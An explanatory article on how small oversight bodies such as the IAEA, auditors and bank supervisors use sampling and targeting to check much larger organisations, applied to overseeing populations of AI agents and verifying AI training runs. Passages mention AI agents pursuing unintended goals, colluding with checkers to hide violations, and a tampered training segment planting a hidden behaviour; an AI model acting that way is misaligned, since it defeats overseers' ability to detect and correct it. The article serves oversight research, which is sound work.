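# How small oversight bodies govern large organisations, and what that shows about overseeing AI populations

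## What does it mean for a few people to oversee a very large organisation?

Auditors, regulators, inspectors and company boards check the conduct of organisations much larger than themselves. They cannot watch everything, so they must decide what to look at and whom to trust for the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, is a well-documented case. Most states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the agency checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It calls this work "safeguards".

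The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors for 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states, or about one inspector for every five sites, according to the 2024 edition of its brochure *IAEA Safeguards*. A single large nuclear power station can employ more people than the whole inspectorate. The number of states has since risen to 192, according to the IAEA evaluator Kristine Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*.

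The inspectors belong to a department of 848 people, many of whom help by analysing samples, satellite images and paperwork at headquarters. Georgia Tech researchers explain that cameras, radiation monitors and seals that reveal tampering keep working between the inspectors' visits, some of which are unannounced. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025, including nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

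### Overseers and oversight ratios

An overseer is a person or body that checks the conduct of others and can act on what it finds. The oversight ratio is the overseer's effort divided by the amount of work overseen. The ratio means little without a stated unit, as the IAEA's numbers for 2023 show.

| Effort | Work overseen | Oversight ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 275 inspectors | 190 states | about 1.4 inspectors per state |
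| 275 inspectors | 1,367 sites | about 0.2 inspectors per site |
| 14,302 days in the field | 1,367 sites | about 10 days per site per year |
| €190 million | 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material | about €805 per significant quantity |

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The averages are only a rough guide, since the sites range from large fuel plants to hospitals that hold a little uranium.

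These ratios can also change at different rates. According to the IAEA, the number of sites has risen by 17% since 2010 and the quantity of material by 37%. If an inspectorate's headcount had stayed the same, its staff per site would have fallen by about 15% and its staff per unit of material by about 27%. Headcount also doesn't reflect changes in equipment. The agency bought 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025, while the number of field verifications fell slightly.

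### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to another person, the agent, who carries it out. (This use of "agent" is older than "AI agent", which means an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction.) The problem arises when the agent knows more about the work than the principal does and wants something different.

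Oversight is difficult when the person being overseen both knows more than the overseer and wants something different. A mechanic knows more about the engine than the car's owner, but if the mechanic cares only about the car, the owner can take the advice. A shop assistant may want to pocket the takings, but cannot easily do so while the shop's owner is standing at the till. Both conditions hold when the mechanic wants to sell an unnecessary repair and the car's owner cannot tell that it is unnecessary.

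The gap in knowledge comes in two forms. Sometimes the principal cannot see what the agent does, as when a night guard may or may not have walked the rounds. Other times the principal, like the car owner, sees the action but lacks the facts to judge it. More watching helps with the guard but does little for the car owner, who needs expertise or a second opinion.

Checking costs money, so a principal normally stops when another hour of checking would cost more than the misconduct it would uncover, and tolerates the rest. This reasoning applies much better to padded expense claims than to nuclear weapons.

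In the IAEA's case, the other states are the principals, in the sense that they rely on each state to keep its promise. The knowledge gap is wide because, according to the IAEA, most of the information it uses comes from the state it is checking. The agency compares its basic procedure to a bank audit. An inspector compares a facility's books with what the state has reported, then confirms that the material is physically there. This works for declared material. But the discovery in 1991 of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, part of it hidden within the declared nuclear programme, showed how poorly the agency could detect what a state had left out of its declarations.

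The overseer is also somebody's agent. The IAEA inspects most of the member states that fund it. In June 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA*, more than half of the member states had not paid their contributions, and the Director General had warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August.

### Four kinds of overseer

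Overseers differ in what they may see and in what they can do about it.

An auditor examines the records an organisation keeps and the evidence behind them, such as contracts, bank confirmations or warehouse stock. The auditor's power lies in the final opinion, in which they approve the accounts, approve them with reservations, or refuse to approve them. Auditors cannot fine or close a company, so they depend on lenders, investors and authorities to react to the opinion.

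Regulators can by law write rules, compel firms to file reports and hand over documents, impose fines and withdraw licences. Day to day, however, they learn about a firm largely from the firm's own reports.

Inspectors examine a site in person, such as a restaurant kitchen or a reactor hall. What they see is harder to fake than a report, but it covers only one place at one time. Some inspectors can shut a site on the spot, while others can only report to a body that has the power to act.

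A board of directors sits at the top of the organisation and can ask for almost any information, block plans and dismiss the chief executive. But its members typically meet only a few times a year, and they see mostly what the managers choose to show them.

Real oversight bodies mix these roles. IAEA inspectors both audit accounts and inspect sites. Each year the agency reports its conclusions to a Board of Governors, which is made up of representatives of member states and can refer a state to the United Nations Security Council. Neither the inspectors nor the Board can fine a government or close a reactor.

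An overseer's access also limits what it can honestly conclude, and the IAEA has written this into its procedures. Many states have accepted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and, when necessary, take samples beyond the declared locations. The agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use only for states that have both this protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force. For states with only the full safeguards agreement, it can conclude at most that the *declared* material did. In its summary for 2023, the IAEA drew the wider conclusion for 74 states and the narrower one for 107.

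An overseer cannot reach a conclusion without access. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) says it warned the government in a letter of 29 January 2026 that, without declarations and access to verify them, it could not conclude that all declared nuclear material was accounted for. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) confirms that the agency drew no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities. Drawing no conclusion is different from finding a violation. An overseer without access can at most tell those with the power to respond that it does not know whether a violation occurred.

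### Four methods and three goals

Small overseers use four main methods to make limited effort go further. Sampling means checking some cases and drawing inferences about the rest; in a random audit, the overseer chooses cases by lot, regardless of their apparent risk. Risk-based targeting means choosing what to check by how likely or how harmful a violation would be. Delegated oversight means having someone else do the checking, often someone who works inside the overseen organisation or is paid by it. Deterrence means that people commit fewer violations because they expect to be caught and penalised, and it can work even in cases that nobody checks.

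The IAEA uses all four. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), its safeguards department asks for better tools to plan random inspections and draw random samples of items. To target its checks, the agency's analysts work out the plausible paths by which a given state could obtain weapons material and plan the checks around the steps on those paths. National authorities keep the first set of accounts. The department describes its mission as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons "through the risk of early detection".

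How much checking is enough depends on the goal, and three goals are easy to confuse. Suppose a company processes a million transactions a year.

Suppose first that the overseer only wants to know how common violations are. If 2% of transactions break the rules, a random audit of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within about one percentage point of the truth. A sample of 1,000 would work almost as well for ten million transactions, because precision depends mainly on sample size.

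Preventing most violations is a different task, and it depends on the detection probability, the chance that the overseer finds a given violation. This probability has to be high enough, given the penalty, that violations are not worth the risk. That may take a little checking or a lot, depending on how severe the penalty is and whether people weigh the risk at all.

Catching every catastrophic violation is much harder. Suppose exactly one of the million transactions would ruin the company and nothing distinguishes it from the rest. A penalty afterwards would not restore the company, so the overseer has to find the transaction in advance. A random audit of 1,000 transactions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the overseer would have to check 950,000, even if a checker always recognised the bad transaction on sight. Targeting can reduce that number only if the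 dangerous transaction looks different from the others.

The IAEA's work falls partly under this last goal. It has 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards, and the disappearance of even one, less than 0.0005% of the total, is the kind of event the agency exists to prevent. The safeguards department's official mission is deterrence, but its head, Massimo Aparo, sets a different standard in the agency's brochure, where he writes of ensuring that no attempt at proliferation goes undetected. Seals and cameras bring the department closer to meeting both standards for declared material, since an inspector who finds a seal intact has good reason to believe that nobody has opened the container since the last measurement. Inspectors have no seals to check on material that a state never declared.

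### Why the question arises for AI

A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and whoever holds the files can run as many copies at once as the available computers allow. An AI population is many AI agents running at once, often copies of one model. A company that wants a thousand more employees has to recruit and train them, but to add a thousand AI agents it needs only more computing power, and it may have them the same day. The number of human overseers does not grow that fast. The IAEA, for example, had about 275 inspectors in October 2022 and almost the same number two years later. People in charge of AI agents can therefore be outnumbered very quickly, and by much more than five to one.

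Both halves of the principal-agent problem, unequal information and differing goals, can apply to AI agents. An agent that has spent hours on a piece of software has processed files and test results that its human supervisor has never opened. Its training may also have left it pursuing something other than what the supervisor intended, in the sense that its behaviour consistently leans towards some other outcome, whether or not it wants things as a person does.

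AI agents differ from a human workforce in ways that make oversight easier in some respects and harder in others. An operator can record everything an AI agent writes and run it again on the same task, which no employer can do with an employee. The operator can also delegate checking to an AI monitor, an AI system that reads the work of other AI systems and flags some of it for people. But copies of one model may share the same flaw, which creates a risk of correlated failure, in which many agents or checkers go wrong together from a shared cause. Agents may also collude, cooperating with each other or with a checker to hide a violation. People disagree about whether running a population of AI agents is much like being a chief executive.

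The oversight ratio here is better measured as hours of human review per hour of agent work, or as the share of money or computing power spent on checking. Headcount is a poor measure because one agent may do ten minutes of work and another a month's.

There are two broad answers to how much oversight a growing AI population needs. One is that oversight must grow with the work, so that ten times as much work calls for ten times as much checking, whoever or whatever does it. The other is that oversight can remain a small quantity, growing far more slowly than the work or even staying fixed, because well-chosen checks on a few cases can govern the rest. A simple formula expresses both:

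effort = c × size^b

Here *size* is the amount of work overseen, *c* is a constant, and *b* is the scaling exponent. Suppose the work grows a hundredfold. If *b* is 1, oversight effort also grows a hundredfold, and the oversight ratio stays the same. If *b* is 0.5, effort grows tenfold and the ratio falls to a tenth of its old value. If *b* is 0, effort does not grow and the ratio falls to a hundredth.

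An overseer can have a low oversight ratio without having a low exponent. One who always checks 1% of cases has a low ratio but an exponent of 1, and will need a hundred times the staff when the work grows a hundredfold. The exponent may also differ between the three goals. As the work grows, the same small team could still estimate the rate of violations long after it had lost any real chance of catching the single worst one.

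## How many cases must be checked to learn about all of them?

The number of cases to check depends on the goal. Estimating how common violations are takes a sample of roughly the same size however many cases there are, but finding a handful of hidden violations can require checking a fixed percentage of all cases.

The formulas for both tasks assume that the overseer draws cases by lot. Picking them haphazardly isn't good enough, because inspectors can favour some items without noticing, as the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) points out. (The IPPC, or International Plant Protection Convention, is a treaty against the spread of plant pests, and this standard explains how inspectors should sample cargo.)

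### Estimating how common violations are

Suppose an overseer draws *n* cases at random and finds that a share *p* of them break the rules. In about 95% of such samples, the true share lies within this distance of *p*:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The formula does not include the size of the population. In the earlier example, where 2% of 1,000 transactions break the rules, the margin of error is 0.9 percentage points.

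An overseer who has no estimate of *p* in advance can plan for the worst case, 50%. The textbook chapter *Sample Size Calculation for a Proportion* shows that a margin of two percentage points then requires 2,401 cases. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the sample to 9,604.

Population size matters a little when the sample is a large part of the whole. The same chapter gives a correction for this, in which *N* is the population size:

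corrected sample = n × N / (n + N − 1)

For a margin of error of two percentage points, the overseer needs to check 1,937 cases out of 10,000, 2,396 out of a million, or 2,401 out of 100 million. A population 10,000 times larger therefore needs a sample only about a quarter larger.

Accuracy depends mainly on the number of cases checked, although many people expect it to depend on the fraction. *A Sample/Population Size Activity* describes a classroom exercise that tests this expectation by having students compare samples of 40 from 400, 100 from 1,000 and 1,000 from 10,000. Each sample is 10% of its population, but the largest is far more accurate than the smallest.

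### Finding at least one bad item

A nuclear inspector checking whether someone has replaced fuel with dummies has a different task. Finding one dummy is enough to raise the alarm, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many there are.

Suppose that *D* of *N* items are bad and the inspector checks *n* of them. Any particular bad item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. Treating the escapes as independent, all *D* bad items escape with probability (1 − n/N)^D. The inspector decides what chance of missing them all is acceptable, calls it β, and solves for *n*:

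n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

The IAEA uses this as its basic formula for sample sizes. The escapes are not quite independent, so the formula tends to give slightly more checks than are needed. Krieger and Burr showed in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case that matters for safeguards.

Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, works through an example for a training course at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A power plant holds 100 fuel assemblies, each with 5.2 kg of uranium-235. For this type of fuel, a significant quantity is 75 kg, so a thief would have to take at least 15 assemblies. The inspectors want a 50% chance of detecting this:

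n = 100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/15)) = 4.5, rounded up to 5

They count all 100 assemblies, then pick five at random and test whether these contain nuclear material.

The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. Geist assigns the highest level to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials closest to weapons use. For the 100 assemblies above, reaching these levels would take 2, 5 and 15 checks respectively.

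A thief might try to avoid detection by taking a little from each part of a plant. A technical manual from the IAEA (1982) examines this strategy using a fuel factory with 67,730 items in seven groups. The inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg of uranium. They set the sample for each group as if the thief would take the whole amount from that group. The samples total 994 checks, or about 1.5% of all items.

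In one of the manual's scenarios, the thief spreads the theft over five groups. The chance of escaping notice is now about 30% in each of the two largest groups and higher in the other three. But the thief has to escape notice in all five, and the chance of that is only 4.4%, so the thief gains nothing by spreading the theft.

The same factory shows that the number of items can be a poor measure of a group's size. One group has 12,000 items of 20 kg and needs 470 checks, while another has 47,760 items of 5 kg and needs 475. The numbers of checks are close because a thief would have to take four times as many of the 5 kg items to steal the same amount.

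### What happens when the population grows

Suppose a store holds 10,000 fuel assemblies instead of 100, and 15 are still enough for a significant quantity. The formula now gives 452 checks. Apart from rounding, inspectors must check about 4.5% of the assemblies in both cases, so the larger store takes a hundred times as much work.

If the thief instead takes 15% of the assemblies, however many there are, the larger store loses 1,500. Five checks still give a 50% chance of finding one of them missing.

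The IPPC's tables for cargo inspection show the same split. These are the numbers of units an inspector must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one infested unit:

| Units in the cargo | If 5% are infested | If 10 units are infested |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 51 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 2,588 |

When the sample is a small part of the population, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answers, with "ln" standing for the natural logarithm:

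n ≈ (N / D) × ln(1/β)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item, ln(1/β) is about 3, so the number of checks the overseer needs is roughly 3 divided by the share of bad items. If 5% are bad, that is 60 checks.

This also gives the scaling exponent. If the number of bad items grows in proportion to the population, N/D stays the same and the exponent is 0, so a sample of fixed size is enough to catch the fault in a population of any size. If the number of bad items stays fixed, the exponent is 1, so the sample must be a fixed fraction of the population. If the number of bad items grows as the square root of the population, the exponent is 0.5.

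The right exponent depends on how much harm the overseer can tolerate. An infestation of 1% means 10 infested units in a cargo of 1,000 but 100 in a cargo of 10,000, as the IPPC notes. An inspector who always looks for the same percentage will therefore let more pests through in larger cargoes. That may be acceptable if each pest does a little damage. If ten infested units are enough to start an outbreak, the inspector has to be able to detect ten in a cargo of any size, so the sample has to grow with the cargo.

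A rule such as "always check 2%" gives about the same chance of detecting an infestation in small and large cargoes if the number of infested units is fixed, but not if the percentage is fixed. If 5% of units are infested, an inspector has about a 19% chance of finding at least one in a cargo of 200, where the rule means checking four units, and is almost certain to find one in a cargo of 10,000, where it means checking 200. If exactly ten units are infested, the chance is about 18–19% in both cargoes.

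Even a large sample with no violations doesn't rule out violations among the unchecked cases. An inspector who checks 59 units from a cargo of 10,000 and finds no infestation can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are infested, but 400 units could still be infested.

### Checks that miss, and faults that cluster

So far, every check has recognised a bad item on sight. Real inspectors overlook things, and some faults are hard to see. If a check recognises a bad item with probability *q*, and a share *p* of a large population is bad, the number of checks becomes:

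n = ln β / ln(1 − q × p)

In practice this means dividing the old number by *q*. For a 5% infestation and 95% confidence, the IPPC's tables give 59 checks if the inspector recognises every infested unit, 74 if they recognise 80%, and 119 if they recognise 50%. At 80%, the 452 checks in the large fuel store would become 565.

More checking cannot always make up for a poor check. If there is only one bad item and inspectors recognise it 80% of the time, examining every item once gives only an 80% chance of detecting it. The formula also assumes that misses are independent, but every check may miss for the same reason if an instrument cannot register a certain kind of fault or if someone has falsified the evidence.

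Nuclear inspectors face a version of this problem because a thief can choose how much to take from each item. Emptying 15 containers leaves a few obvious gaps. Taking a little from each of many containers creates more bad items, but a quick test will miss them all. Inspectors therefore mix their methods. In one of Geist's examples, with 200 containers of 5 kg each and a target of 50% again, the basic formula gives ten checks. The IAEA's software divides these into six quick tests for nuclear material, three measurements of how much is there, and one laboratory analysis precise enough to reveal a shortfall of around 1%.

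The second correction is for clustering. It is often cheaper to open one crate and check everything in it than to take one fruit from each of many crates. But fruit from the same crate tends to be alike, so the second fruit adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *m* is the number of items checked in each cluster, and *r* measures how alike the items in a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than items from different clusters) to 1 (identical). Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 transactions by taking 20 from each of 50 branches. If *r* is 0, the sample is as informative as 1,000 transactions picked independently. If *r* is only 0.1, it is as informative as about 345. If *r* is 1, because each branch's transactions are either all honest or all fraudulent, it is as informative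 as 50, one for each branch.

Clustering can ruin a search for bad items too. A cargo might hold 10,000 fruit in 100 crates, with five crates completely infested and the others clean. An inspector who picks 59 fruit at random from the whole cargo has a 95% chance of finding an infested one. But if the inspector takes all 59 from one randomly chosen crate, the chance is 5%, the same as from checking a single fruit.

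The remedy is to spread the checks over many clusters. Calculating how many checks are needed is harder, because the number depends on how strong the clustering is, which the IPPC says inspectors generally don't know. The same uncertainty would arise with many copies of one AI model, which may form a single cluster.

### Inspecting AI chips

These formulas have already shaped proposals for overseeing AI. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could check that nobody had secretly trained an AI model in breach of agreed rules. Large training runs need many specialised chips. In Shavit's scheme, at random moments about once every ten days, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and finding one with a fingerprint from a forbidden run would expose the run.

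In the terms used above, *N* is the number of chips an owner has and *D* is the number the forbidden run needs. The chance that a chip used for a month has saved at least one fingerprint, about 95%, replaces *q*. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end. The first two rows are for runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and PaLM, Google's from 2022. The other two are for larger models that Shavit projected.

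| Size of the forbidden run | Chips needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Along each row, a hundred times as many chips require about a hundred times as many inspections. The inspectors must examine a nearly fixed fraction of the stockpile, about 24% a year for a run the size of GPT-3. Down each column, the number of inspections falls, because a larger run uses more chips and inspecting any one of them can reveal it. If the forbidden run grew in proportion to the stockpile, the number of inspections would stay the same. A run that occupied 1% of the chips for a year would take about 240 inspections to detect, whether the owner had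 a thousand chips or ten million.

Shavit concluded that a body about the size of the IAEA's inspectorate could watch for the largest AI training runs worldwide. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as the leading chip of the time, and a forbidden run the size of Chinchilla-280B. Catching such a run would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year.

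That staffing estimate may not hold. As chips get faster, a training run of a given size needs fewer of them, so inspectors have to examine more chips to detect it. Several owners could also each lend a few chips to a shared run. To catch such runs, Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as if they had one owner, which is practical only when the target is a very large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that developers can increasingly spread a training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

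The scheme also depends on a complete list of chips. Random sampling from the list cannot reveal chips that are missing from it, just as the IAEA's sampling of declared fuel cannot reveal fuel that a state has hidden.

### Re-running part of a training run

After finding a chip's fingerprint, the inspectors must still establish what the training run did. Its owner can supply records, but these may be false. One option Scher and Thiergart discuss is to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results.

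Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this approach on small AI models. A short stretch of training, restarted from a saved state with the same data, gives almost the same result each time. Repeating a whole training run does not show whether the original was done honestly, because two honest runs from different random starting points produce different models.

SciCheck therefore divides a training run into segments of 50 steps. The scientist saves the model's state at the start and end of each segment, and commits to these records by placing a cryptographic fingerprint of them on a public ledger. The verifier then picks *k* segments at random, reruns them, and checks whether each one ends in the state the scientist saved.

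Suppose the scientist skipped a share *s* of the training and made up the records for it. Each draw lands on a genuine segment with probability 1 − s at most, so the whole run passes with probability at most:

(1 − s)^k

The formula does not include the length of the run, because the fault again makes up a fixed share of the whole. The researchers compared the formula's predictions with the results of drawing ten segments from each fabricated run. They did this for three types of neural network, with 45 runs for each type and each level of fabrication.

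| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured, lowest to highest of the three types |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The clear exception is the 49%, which comes from an image-recognition network with 10% of its training fabricated. It passed 22 of its 45 runs. The researchers traced those 22 and found that in 21 of them, none of the ten draws had landed on a fabricated segment. They had expected the draws to miss every fabricated segment in 30% of runs, but this happened in 47%. Chance alone would produce a result this extreme only a little over 1% of the time, but one such outlier among nine measurements is not very surprising.

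The remaining run passed even though the verifier drew the one segment in which the scientist had stopped training partway, after 35 of the 50 steps. Repeating an image network's training on the researchers' hardware does not give exactly the same result, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch. This segment's error was 0.58, under the limit of 0.65. The formula assumes that every fabricated segment fails when the verifier draws it.

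The researchers also tried detectors that took less work, reading only the statistics the scientist had reported without rerunning anything. These failed against fabrication. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, they rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The forged statistics were copies of genuine ones with noise added.

Once the verifier has the necessary equipment and records, checking more segments takes little extra time. Drawing 29 segments instead of ten would catch at least 95% of runs in which 10% of the segments were fabricated, and would take between one and four seconds for models of this size. However, the verifier must first do its own full training run to learn how much mismatch is normal. With that run included, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again.

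The guarantee also requires the scientist to commit to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will check. If the verifier reveals its selections during training, the scientist can wait until all ten have come up and then fabricate the rest of the run without risk of detection.

A scientist who tampers with just one segment, for example to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, is much less likely to be caught. The chance that ten draws include that segment equals the share of the run that they cover. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this was 12% for the shortest runs and 1.5% for the longest.

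## Does oversight effort grow in step with the size of what is overseen?

In most organisations studied, oversight effort grows slightly more slowly than size. Exponents for managers and bank supervisors mostly lie between 0.6 and 1. These exponents describe what overseers actually do, whereas the sampling formulas give the number of checks needed to reach a particular goal.

Researchers estimate an exponent by comparing many organisations of different sizes. Taking logarithms turns the formula *effort = c × size^b* into a straight line:

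log(effort) = log(c) + b × log(size)

The scaling exponent *b*, which economists call an elasticity, is the slope of the line. Doubling the size multiplies effort by 2^b, so an exponent of 0.5 means 41% more effort.

### Managers and lawyers

*How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) counts the people whose main job is to coordinate others or settle their conflicts. These are managers in companies, agencies and universities, and lawyers in cities.

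| Who they counted | Size measured by | Observations | Exponent | Increase when size doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in US cities | Working population | 422 | 1.28 | 143% |
| Managers in US federal agencies | Employees | 121 | 0.94 | 92% |
| Managers in Norwegian companies | Employees | 802 | 0.91 | 88% |
| Managers in US universities (bachelor's level and above) | Employees | 1,344 | 0.85 | 80% |
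| Managers in US two-year colleges | Employees | 1,058 | 0.81 | 75% |
| Managers in South Korean companies | Employees | 2,759 | 0.72 | 65% |

All the exponents for managers are below 1, even allowing for statistical error. Larger organisations therefore have fewer managers per employee, contrary to their reputation for being top-heavy. If a small Norwegian company has ten employees per manager, a company a thousand times larger would have about 19.

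However, managers also plan, assign work and keep teams from duplicating each other's efforts. The exponent for managers equals the exponent for oversight only if managers in large and small organisations spend the same share of their time checking on people, and headcounts don't show whether they do. Lawyers are an even worse proxy for oversight because many of them draft contracts or wills and don't check anyone's conduct. The 1.28 exponent therefore reflects how fast dealings and disputes multiply in a city more than it reflects oversight.

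### Why dividing an organisation reduces the need for managers

Yang and colleagues explain the gap between cities and companies with a simple model. Suppose an organisation has *f* workers, and any two of them may clash, for example by duplicating work or falling out, with probability μ. The expected number of clashes is the number of pairs times this probability:

clashes = μ × f(f − 1) / 2

If each manager can resolve θ clashes, the organisation needs this number of managers:

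managers ≈ μ × f² / (2θ)

The number of managers grows with the square of the number of workers, so the exponent is 2. If 1% of pairs of workers clash and each manager can resolve ten clashes, a hundred workers (4,950 pairs) have about 50 clashes and need five managers. A thousand workers (499,500 pairs) have about 5,000 clashes and need 500 managers, a hundred times as many.

If the thousand workers are instead split into ten departments of 100, and people in different departments never clash, each department needs five managers and the organisation needs 50. Each additional department of 100 needs another five, so the number of managers grows in proportion to the number of workers, and the exponent falls from 2 to 1.

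Departments add overhead, such as the procedures that connect them, so in the model they are worthwhile only in organisations above a certain size. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an organisation without departments could grow to about 200 workers before the cost of managers cancelled out everything the workers produced. Under their assumptions, it would have about 400 managers by then.

The model fits the broad pattern better than the exact numbers. Bacteria are the closest thing in the study to a fully mixed system, because most of their proteins can drift into contact with one another. The number of genes that regulate other genes grows with an exponent of 1.65 in smaller bacteria and 1.37 in larger ones, well above 1 but short of 2. For divided organisations, the basic model gives an exponent of 1, but the measured exponents are lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that economies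 of scale might explain the difference, but they do not derive the lower values. They also judged how divided each kind of organisation is from general descriptions rather than measurements.

Wikipedia offers a more direct test, because its edit histories show who interacts with whom. In *What makes Individual I's a Collective We; Coordination mechanisms & costs*, Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2023) used these records to find clusters of contributors who interact mainly with each other. The number of clusters grew more slowly than the number of people (with an exponent of 0.69), while the number of administrators and automated bots grew almost in proportion to the number of clusters (with an exponent of 1.09). This suggests that Wikipedia's overseers look after groups, and that oversight grows more slowly than the number of people because the groups get larger as well as more numerous.

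Yang and colleagues found that organisations whose staff were spread more evenly across occupations tended to have more managers than their size would predict. The correlation was 0.59 when they compared whole industries, but only 0.20 among federal agencies, where occupational diversity accounts for about 4% of the variation in manager numbers that size doesn't explain.

Larger organisations have more kinds of job, but the number of kinds grows more slowly than the number of employees. Yang, Holehouse and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling laws for function diversity and specialization* that the number of distinct occupations grows with an exponent of 0.50 in federal agencies and 0.46 in Norwegian companies. An agency with a thousand times as many employees would have about 32 times as many occupations. If overseers can write one set of rules for each kind of job, the work of writing rules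 may grow much more slowly than the work of applying them.

### Bank supervisors

Unlike managers, who belong to the organisation they oversee, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, oversees from outside. It supervises the parent companies of American banks, and its staff record how many hours they spend on each company.

In their March 2016 slides, *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend reported that the hours supervisors spend on a bank grow as its assets to the power of 0.62. In a Liberty Street Economics blog post with the same title (2016), they wrote that a bank twice the size therefore receives "62 percent more hours". The correct figure is 54%, because 2^0.62 is 1.54. An exponent can be read as a percentage only for small differences in size. For example, a bank that is 1% larger receives about 0.62% more hours.

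The post makes the same mistake about the years after the 2008 financial crisis. It reports 65% more hours for large banks and 19% fewer for small ones. The underlying coefficients, 0.65 and −0.19, are differences in natural logarithms, so the actual changes are about 92% more and 17% fewer.

The exponent also changed in later analyses. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend's April 2016 working paper, which has the same title as the slides, gives 0.96 when comparing all banks with one another and 0.68 when comparing each bank only with itself at other times. The second figure may be lower because supervisors take time to move staff when a bank grows. Adjusting for the number of legal entities within each bank, a measure of its complexity, lowered the 0.96 to 0.77.

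Five years later, a revised study, *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021), again found an exponent just under 1 across banks. The exponent fell to about 0.8 when the study accounted separately for the extra attention given to banks with over $10 billion in assets. The 0.62 is therefore at the low end of a range that extends almost to 1.

Supervisors may spend more hours on a large bank because the work is harder or because they care more about the result, so an exponent near 1 does not show that a bank twice as large is twice as hard to supervise. To separate these reasons, Eisenbach and colleagues needed to know how much good an hour of supervision does. Comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks would not show this, because supervisors spend more time on banks already in trouble.

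The economists instead looked for differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in the same Federal Reserve district need more. They estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress the following year by 2.3 percentage points on average, from a baseline of 5.3%. (Severe stress here means that the bank fails or receives one of the two worst ratings.)

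They then calculated how fast hours would have to grow with a bank's size to keep its risk of distress the same. The exponent was 0.52 when distress meant severe stress, 0.60 when it meant failure and 0.76 when it meant very low profits, though the last was not clearly different from 1. Larger banks thus appear easier to supervise, dollar for dollar. Supervisors still give them hours nearly in proportion to their size, apparently because a large bank's failure would do more damage.

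This concern grew after 2008. The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by roughly 50%, but after accounting for differences in bank size and rating, supervisory hours rose by about 90% at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and fell by over 20% at smaller ones. In the economists' model, this shift reduced risk at large banks but increased it by more at small banks, so average risk across all banks rose. The 2022 version in the *Journal of Finance* has the same conclusion.

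The move may still have been right. The average gives a small local bank the same weight as a giant one, and the increase was much smaller when the economists weighted banks by size. Even the weighted average may understate the harm that a giant bank's failure does to other banks. But the case shows that an overseer with limited staff can increase its effort in one place by reducing it in another, even while its total effort is growing.

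### Auditors and moderators

Audit fees have a lower exponent. Accounting researchers usually find that fees rise with the client's total assets to the power of about 0.5, so a company with four times the assets pays about twice as much. Total assets alone explain roughly 70% of the variation in fees.

One likely reason is that auditors look for errors that are large relative to the company. An error of $1 million could mislead investors in a small firm but would hardly matter in a giant one. A sample of much the same size can then serve for a much larger population, as it can when inspectors look for an infestation that affects a fixed percentage of a cargo. But fees can differ from effort, because a large client may bargain harder, and researchers can rarely see how many hours the auditors worked.

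Some bank supervisors also charge fees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US regulator, sets its fees to reflect its estimated costs. In their working paper, Eisenbach and colleagues put the exponent relating these fees to a bank's assets at 0.7, which means that fees grow more slowly than assets. The regulator chose this pattern by charging a lower rate on each additional dollar of assets.

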